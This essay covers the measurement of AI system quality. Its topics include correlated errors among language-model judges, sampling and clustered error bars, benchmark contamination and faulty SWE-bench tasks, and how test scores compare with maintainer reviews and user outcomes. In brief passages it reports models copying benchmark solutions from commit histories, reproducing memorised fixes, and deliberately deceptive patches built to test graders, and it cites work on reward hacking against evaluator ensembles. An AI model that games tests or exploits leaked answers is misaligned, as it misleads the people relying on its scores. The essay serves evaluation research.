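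Neither study gives a value of ρ for a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for nine models from seven companies. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority label from 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The result was similar when the models chose the better of two answers, as judges often do.

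The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. On two similar data sets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer needs reference labels to find out which judge is best. The panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member on the main data set, so it offers some protection against choosing a weak judge.

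Kohli's sample included many items on which people disagreed, which might explain some of the correlation between judges. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges. Keeping one judge per company lowered that figure to 1.9, as did asking all nine to reason step by step. Sampling the same model repeatedly is a poor substitute for using different models. Yang, Hou and Yang found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 in panels made up of repeated samples from one model.

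### What agreement and disagreement show

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. Applied to judges, with p₁ and p₂ as the shares of bad outputs that each one passes, it is:

P(both pass a bad output) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two judges that each pass 20% of bad summaries, with errors correlated at 0.6, will both pass 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, of them. With independent errors it would be 4%. The same calculation for good summaries gives these approximate counts for System A:

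| | Good summaries | Bad summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 605 | 41 | 646 |
| Judges disagree | 50 | 38 | 88 |
| Both judges fail | 45 | 221 | 266 |

The two judges agree with each other on 91% of the summaries, but each agrees with the lawyers on only 87%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this pattern in real data, even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. High agreement shows that it makes little difference which judge the company uses, but both may still be wrong about the same summaries.

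Disagreement is more informative, because when two judges give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Each of the 88 disagreements therefore reveals a mistake before any lawyer reads the summary. The disputed summaries are also a good use of lawyers' time, since 43% of them are bad, compared with 6% of those that both judges passed. But lawyers who read only the disputed summaries would miss the 41 bad ones that both judges passed.

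Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 91% of the items on which they all agreed and 63% of those on which they disagreed. Unanimity is therefore a good sign, but a much weaker one than it would be if the judges erred independently. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, compared with the panel's 9%.

Comparing judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges give a summary 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and all five may have overrated it by two points. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone are not enough to distinguish such cases. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions about the errors.

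### Panels that use outside information

Human grades can show which judges to trust. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on human grades to estimate which of ten judges would agree with people on each text. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, then picked the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weighted their scores accordingly. When it graded whether answers stuck to their source documents, its scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten.

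The gain was smaller on one of the other data sets, where Jury-on-Demand scored 0.44 and the best single judge scored 0.43. The predictors also generalized only partly to subject areas missing from their training data.

A majority vote without such information can miss answers that some of the models get right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

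A reference answer can matter more than the number of judges. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, to answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same models, at the same levels, then graded all the answers with whatever marking guidance the exam boards had published. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores. The choice of judge explained 0.2%, and the rest came from judges disagreeing about particular answers.

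Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer, where there was one, made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut the judges' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and raised scores by 7.4 points out of 100. The judges could still separate better from worse answers to a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the difference in scores between better and worse answers shrank by about two-thirds.

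No human marked these answers, so the study shows that official answers make judges agree, but not that they make judges right. *RAVEL* (2026) provides some evidence on accuracy. In its writing tasks, a high-quality reference text did more than any other part of the judge's instructions to align the judge's preferences with people's. But a mistaken reference, like the false solutions in the physics study, could lead five contract judges to agree almost perfectly on the wrong verdicts.

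### Checks with known answers

Some checks don't rely on another model's opinion. The tester either knows the right verdict or knows that two verdicts should match.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Failure to notice a particular kind of mistake | Failure to notice kinds that nobody planted |
| Computed answers | Acceptance of a wrong date, sum or other calculable fact | Poor judgment about clarity or importance |
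| Swapped order | A preference for the first or last answer | A preference for longer answers, or any other that doesn't depend on order |
| Reworded outputs | Verdicts that depend on wording or layout | The same wrong verdict on every version |
| Executable tests | Verdicts that conflict with a rule somebody has programmed | Mistakes about anything the program doesn't test |

A tester can plant one mistake in a good output and check whether the judge fails that output. The judge must also grade the original, because a judge that failed everything would catch every planted mistake.

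In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six judges this way on records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. The test set had 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs. Each copy had one mistake, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Ghafouri scored each judge by the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged.

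Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the incorrect ones. When judges saw the full run, including the hospital system's responses, the gap between the two rates rose to 75 points. Similarly, a judge grading a contract summary needs the contract to check whether a notice period is right. Combining all six judges widened the gap only to about 85 points, from 81 for the best single judge, because their errors largely overlapped.

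Programs and judges missed different mistakes. The benchmark's own grading program passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test. A stricter program that checked each step caught all 38 but none of the 60 wrong medical codes. A majority of the judges flagged every wrong code, but only 35% of the runs in which the agent misreported a value. Sometimes a judge's explanation included the contradiction, but its verdict was still "safe".

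Together, the stricter program and the majority of judges caught 97% of the planted errors. Ghafouri designed both the program and the errors, so the combination may do worse on mistakes nobody anticipated. If 1% of real runs contained an error, only about a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right.

The company could compute a known answer, such as a contract's end date from its start date and length, and check that the judge fails summaries that give a different date. Lin used simpler known answers: blank answer sheets, which got zero in all 432 gradings, and official answers, which got at least 90% of the marks in 285 of 288. A mediocre judge could also pass checks this easy, so they can only detect a broken one.

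Contradictory pairs can reveal a judge's mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer. If one summary gives a notice period of 30 days and an otherwise identical one gives 60, a judge that passes both has made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on pairs of contradictory claims, which exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct pair of verdicts.

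Swapping the order of the answers is possible only when a judge compares two of them. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges that Yang, Hou and Yang tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order. Averaging over both orders cancels a preference for position but not one for length, because the longer answer is the same one each time.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested whether judges gave the same verdict when an output's wording, layout or length changed but its content did not. A judge that gave everything the same grade would pass these tests, so the researchers also rewrote some outputs to reverse the correct verdict. None of the four judges they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. Changes such as extra blank lines often affected verdicts more than rewording did, though most tests had only about ten items.

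An executable test for contract summaries could check that every date and amount in the summary appears in the contract. It wouldn't detect a missing renewal clause unless somebody had listed the clauses a summary must cover. Judges may also miss omissions. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. The company should delete important clauses from some good summaries and check whether its judge fails the edited versions.

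## What the sampled items say about the wider run of tasks

Suppose the company grades all 400 summaries correctly, and 280 of them (70%) pass. It then knows how its assistant did on those 400 contracts, but its advertisement is about all the contracts that customers send.

The rate on customers' contracts may differ from 70% because the 400 contracts the company drew happened to be unusually easy or hard. A larger sample reduces that error. But some kinds of contract may have had little or no chance of getting into the sample, and drawing more contracts in the same way won't fix that.

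### The error bar on a pass rate

The usual error bar covers only the luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the method for language models by treating a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For a pass rate b on n unrelated items, the standard error is:

√[b(1 − b) / n]

For the 400 summaries, the 95% interval is ±4.5 points, as it was for the lawyers' grades alone.

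The interval applies to the larger population, not to the 400 contracts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval, so a clear difference between two models on the fixed set may not be clear on the wider one. Even if a new version beat the old one on the company's 400 contracts, that might not show that it would do better on the next 400.

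The variance in the assistant's average score comes partly from which questions are in the test and partly from its answers changing between attempts. Running the assistant several times on each contract reduces only the second part. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, unlimited attempts would remove two-thirds of the variance, and only adding more questions could reduce the rest.

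Miller also gives the number of items needed to detect a difference of δ between two systems that answer the same questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on one question. The constants are set for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With plausible values, detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions. To detect System A's four-point lead over System B, the company would need expert grades on about 1,070 contracts, if the two systems' grades on the same contract correlate at 0.5.

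### Contracts from the same client

These formulas treat the contracts as unrelated. Suppose instead that the 400 come from 40 clients, ten from each. A client's contracts often share a template, so an assistant that misreads one will probably misread others. If grades within a client correlate at 0.2, the effective sample size is:

400 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 143

This formula also gave the number of independent judges in a panel. The margin of error is now ±7.5 points instead of ±4.5. More contracts from the same 40 clients could not raise the effective sample size above 200 (40 / 0.2). Two contracts from each of 200 clients would raise it to 333 with the same amount of grading.

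Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the data. For every pair of items in the same group, the analyst multiplies the two items' distances from the average score. If items in a group tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive, and adding them to the variance widens the error bar. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 within each problem, so the 0.2 in the contract example is not extreme.

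### Small samples and rare failures

The error bar formula is an approximation that works for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which 95% intervals computed from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals were also unreliable in small samples.

Many specialised tests have few items of each type. CUAD, a public collection that Bowyer and colleagues cite, has 510 contracts of 25 types, or about 20 per type. If the assistant passed all 20 contracts of one type, the usual formula would give 100% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would run from 84% to 100%.

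Finding no failures in a sample is also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the company checks 300 summaries for any that reverse who bears liability, and finds none. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%, or roughly 3/n for a sample of n summaries. At 100,000 summaries a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 summaries that reverse liability. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 summaries without a failure.

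The bound is higher if the judge does the checking and misses some failures. If the judge catches 80% of reversed liabilities, the bound is 3 / (0.80 × 300), or 1.25%. If it catches half, the bound is 2%. Planting reversed liabilities among the items would measure the judge's catch rate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries rises, which makes it possible to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were tested, but they can't cover kinds of request that are missing from the test.

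### The mix of tasks

The assistant's 70% pass rate is an average over routine and hard contracts. Suppose it passes on 80% of routine contracts and 30% of hard ones, and that 80% of the contracts in the test are routine. One customer, a practice that handles complex deals, sends equal numbers of routine and hard contracts. The table also includes a second assistant that does slightly worse on routine contracts and better on hard ones.

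| | Routine contracts | Hard contracts | Test (80% routine) | Practice (50% routine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's assistant | 80% | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| Another assistant | 75% | 40% | 68% | 57.5% |

The company's assistant scores 15 points lower in the practice than on the test and loses its lead, without any grading error or bad luck.

The company can correct for the mix by reweighting. It calculates a pass rate for each kind of contract and averages the rates in the proportions found in real use, which here gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. This estimate is less precise than if the company had tested 200 of each kind, because only 80 of the 400 test contracts are hard and they count for half the result. The margin is ±5.5 points instead of ±4.2.

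Reweighting requires a record of the real workload, because the test doesn't show that half the practice's contracts are hard. The company also has to sort the contracts in that record into the same categories as the test, and those categories have to be narrow enough that the contracts in each are about equally difficult. If the hard contracts in the test are forty-page leases and the practice's are two hundred pages long, the 30% is probably too high.

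### Testing on past work

A company with such a record can skip the reweighting and sample its test items from the record. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A language-model judge measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the model's release, in real conversations. Any fixed leniency in the judge affects both sets of rates, so comparing them mainly tests the sample and the simulation.

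When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the sampled conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. For the same kinds of misbehaviour, prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave correctly predicted the direction 54% of the time, which is little better than chance. Such difficult prompts are still useful for finding failures.

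The sizes of the rates were harder to predict. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five, but the worst was too low by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change, partly because many rates hardly changed. Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging for the contract company, because it could have a new version summarise last quarter's contracts without simulating anything.

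Even a random sample of past work can have gaps. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data. If the contract company's most cautious clients have the most complex contracts and refuse to let it reuse their documents, its sample will be easier than its work as a whole.

### Work that is hard to grade

Reweighting can't make up for work that the test leaves out entirely. Suppose 30% of customers' requests had no chance of being included in the test, and the assistant passes 70% of the rest. Its overall pass rate could then be anywhere from 49% to 79%, depending on how it does on the missing requests. The usual error bar doesn't include this uncertainty.

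The tasks missing from a test are unlikely to resemble those in it, because fair grading requires clear instructions and a result that someone can check. A summary of a signed lease can be graded fairly, but two weeks of emails with a client who is still deciding what the lease should say cannot, because that work has neither clear instructions nor a checkable result.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, to the US labour market. Wang and colleagues used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches they checked. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Legal work made up 0.3% of the examples and management 1.4%, although 70% of legal tasks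 and 88% of management tasks are digital. Wang and colleagues think that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to specify and verify. They didn't test this against other explanations, for example that people who build benchmarks tend to know programming best.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for AI programming, shows how the selection happens. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports and change requests in open-source software. A model has to write a code change that passes the project's own tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the benchmark's builders kept only changes that a project had accepted and that came with new tests. Human reviewers then removed over two-thirds of the remaining tasks for unclear descriptions, unsuitable tests or similar problems.

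Each filter made grading fairer but also narrowed the sample. About 90% of the remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. All 500 come from twelve projects, and nearly half come from one of them, the web framework Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small, well-described repairs to well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new feature for a client who hasn't decided what the feature should do.

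### How benchmark builders choose items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark's builders had chosen the items and analysed the results.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Used some random sampling | 17.1% |
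| Used only random sampling | 7.0% |
| Used only data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Used such data for part of the sample | another 27.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article. The most common approach, used at least partly by 55.2% of benchmarks, was to define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from across it. This is a reasonable way to include every kind of task, but the overall pass rate then depends on how many items of each kind the builders picked, so it needs reweighting before it can describe real use.

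The low figure for statistical tests is the easiest to improve. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that computes clustered intervals and similar statistics from evaluation results, all with methods that are decades old. Sampling is harder to improve. An error bar on a benchmark of convenient items shows how much the score might change with more items chosen the same way, which is seldom what a buyer wants to know.

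### Items the system has already seen

A sample can also stop being representative after its builders publish it. If a model trained on the test items and their solutions, which researchers call contamination, its score on them will overstate how well it does on new tasks.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older test, and withdrew its support in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The company had used another model to try to draw the solutions out of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

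OpenAI also found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%) of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. Often the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One task's tests failed any patch that didn't contain a function named "get_annotation", although a correct repair could use another name or no new function.

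Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, after inspecting 40 of the hardest. OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, which is 16% of the full 500, and it didn't audit the other 362. Its choice of tasks also made it easier to find tests that reject good patches, because these show up among the tasks a model fails. Tests that accept bad patches show up among the tasks a model passes, and finding them takes a separate check, such as review by the project's maintainers.

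Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two don't simply cancel out. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the task leaves out, so it can pass a test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning used details from the software's later release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

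### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and retracted the recommendation in July 2026.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
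| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks audited in depth | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty tasks found | about 82 | 200 in one review, 249 in another |
| Share of all tasks | about 16% | about 30% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

In the first review of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers examined each task. The two reviews disagreed on some cases, but both found that more than a quarter of the test was faulty.

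If 30% of the tasks are faulty, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% would have passed at least a third of the faulty tasks too. Some of those have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete repair can pass. Solutions to others may have leaked. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

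Such faults may affect scores more than rankings. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, and found that 25 of its 98 graded tasks had tests that depended on a name or file path the model could not infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Removing the affected tests shifted the systems' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged, the same pattern as with ImageNet.

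A buyer can't easily make this correction for the two tests that OpenAI audited. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without listing the faulty tasks, so outsiders can't recompute the scores on the sound ones. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

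### Keeping the items secret

Test builders can prevent much of this by writing new tasks and withholding them. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests models on data their developers never see. Engineers wrote 100 new programming tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which released only 24 of them. Before using a task, the builders confirmed that its reference solution got full marks and the unchanged code got none. Nearly half the tasks also came with extra patches, some deliberately lazy or deceptive, that the grader had to classify correctly.

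These precautions make the grades more trustworthy, but the sample is still unrepresentative because the builders chose the final 100 tasks for being difficult for current models. Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 67.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would complete an ordinary request. With only 100 tasks, the difference between that score and GPT-6 Astra's 63.7% isn't statistically significant, even though each model attempted every task five times.

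The contract company has an advantage over the builders of public tests, because most of its customers' contracts were never on the internet. But it can still contaminate its own sample if its developers read the failed summaries, adjust the assistant until those contracts pass, and then test on the same 400. The score will then rise whether or not the assistant has improved on anything else. The company should test each release on a new random sample of recent contracts that the developers haven't seen, drawn from many clients.

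## Where automated scores have been compared with results in use

A precise estimate of the experts' pass rate doesn't measure how often customers rely on the summaries. Suppose the company tracks how lawyers at its customers' offices use 1,000 summaries. Of the 700 that experts would pass, lawyers rely on 75% without reworking them and redo the rest, perhaps because the clause numbers are missing or the client cares about a point that the summary leaves out. Of the 300 that experts would fail, lawyers rely on 10% because they miss the error. The company advertised about seven in ten, but lawyers rely on 525 + 30 = 555 of the summaries, or 55.5%, even if every expert grade was right.

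Researchers have measured gaps between automated scores and results in use, most carefully in software, where the scores came from executable tests rather than language-model judges. Tests don't give answers higher scores for being long or for coming from a related model, so these comparisons isolate a problem that any grader can have, which is checking only part of what users need. A judge with a broad rubric may check more than a test does, so the size of the gap in software doesn't carry over directly to judges.

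### Patches that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of the two standards.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had produced for 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the 31 that had failed served as a separate check. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the models to write proper ones.

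Reviewers also reject good work, so a low acceptance rate alone is weak evidence about AI. The maintainers therefore reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Much of the disagreement seems to be over finishing touches, because they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%.

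About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate, counting every attempt that failed the tests as a rejection, was 34.9 points lower before adjusting for the human baseline and 24.2 points lower afterward, with a standard error of 2.7. This implies that maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or about 55% after the adjustment. Without the human baseline, readers would attribute to the models ten points of the gap that come from strict or inconsistent reviewing.

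The contract company needs a baseline too. If lawyers also rework 15% of the summaries that experienced colleagues write, the company should compare the assistant's 55.5% with 85%, not 100%.

### How firm the gap is

Dividing by 0.68 applies the inversion formula again, with the maintainers as the judge. It assumes that they have a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, so they never accept a patch that deserves rejection. The assumed specificity has little effect on the result, since if they accepted 5% of such patches, the adjusted share of test-passing patches fit to merge would be about 52% instead of 55%.

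The size of the baseline sample matters more. With 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, and the standard error of 2.7 does not include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 17 to 30 points. The standard error is also calculated as if the patches were unrelated, although up to five of them address the same issue and only four people reviewed them all. If the maintainers recognised some human patches from the first review, the 68% acceptance rate is too high and the gap looks larger than it is.

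OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark showed that tests can also reject patches a maintainer would accept. The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, were a check on this, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7%). But with so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 18%, which would cut the gap roughly in half. The evidence for a substantial gap is therefore strong, but the 24-point estimate is imprecise.

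When METR instead counted a patch as a success if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Some rejected patches were nearly ready, so how much the gap affects a project depends on how long the remaining work on them takes.

### Why maintainers rejected them

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. From least to most serious, the reasons were poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions; breaking other code in the project; and a failure of core functionality, where the patch passed the tests but didn't properly fix the problem. Failures of core functionality would worry a buyer most, because the tests were meant to catch them.

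The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its test-passing patches. The next model, Claude Opus 4, passed review hardly more often. It improved mostly by producing more patches that passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models. These differences can't be seen from test scores alone, since Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks (60, 61 and 63).

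METR also tested whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance was growing. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this could be chance, since the standard error was 5.5. For models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in scikit-learn the trend was reversed. These results give little reason to believe that tests were becoming less informative over this period.

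Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that projects usually run, and some of the issues were years old. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the study doesn't measure the gap for current models.

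### The time it takes to finish

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, examined the work that remains after a patch passes its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff, not the projects' maintainers, then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

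Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Finding no mergeable patch among four is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%, a range that includes the later study's 37%. The tasks were also larger, with human patches that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

All four patches that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function. Documentation and formatting were about as bad in patches that passed as in patches that failed, so in this small sample the test result gave almost no information about the qualities it didn't measure.

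METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests. The original developers had spent 1.3 hours on an average task, so a passing patch still left about a third of the work. These are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards. A small company might accept the same patches right away for an internal tool.

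### Whether developers work faster

A patch might still be valuable to a developer who knows the project if it saves most of the work. A trial randomly selected the tasks on which experienced open-source developers could use AI tools. Using data collected between February and June 2025, METR (2026) estimates that allowing the tools slowed the developers by 20%. The confidence interval was wide, from about 2% to 39%. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help, and few people who knew those scores would have predicted a slowdown.

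METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because a growing number of developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI. Others, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A test set without the hardest contracts has the same problem, except that here the missing tasks are those where AI does best. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their output. METR thinks recent models do speed developers up materially.

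Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but depend on people's impressions. In May 2026, respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported a median threefold gain in speed and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. They estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, the middle of the period in which the trial measured a slowdown. The respondents weren't the developers in the trial, and this estimate was of value rather than speed. But METR expects gains in speed to exceed gains in value, which makes the two results harder to reconcile. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

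The contract company could ask lawyers whether the summaries save them time, but a record of what the lawyers reworked and how long it took would be much better evidence.

### Medical advice to the public

In the software studies, the people using the models' output were experts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested models with users who weren't. The trial, at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever sources they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

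Each participant read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and habits, and imagined being that patient. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models, and ran a version of the experiment in which GPT-4o played the patient.

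| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models named a relevant condition nearly every time, but their users did worse on that measure than people who used a web search.

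In transcripts of conversations with participants, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when they had the whole case. Participants often left out details that the model needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

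The second loss was larger. About two-thirds of the conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of the final answers did. The models produced an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Participants chose among them barely better than chance, as 38.7% of the conditions they listed were right. The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

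Neither benchmark questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for a trial, predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. When simulated patients did ten points better on one case than on another, people did only two to three points better at choosing the course of action, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

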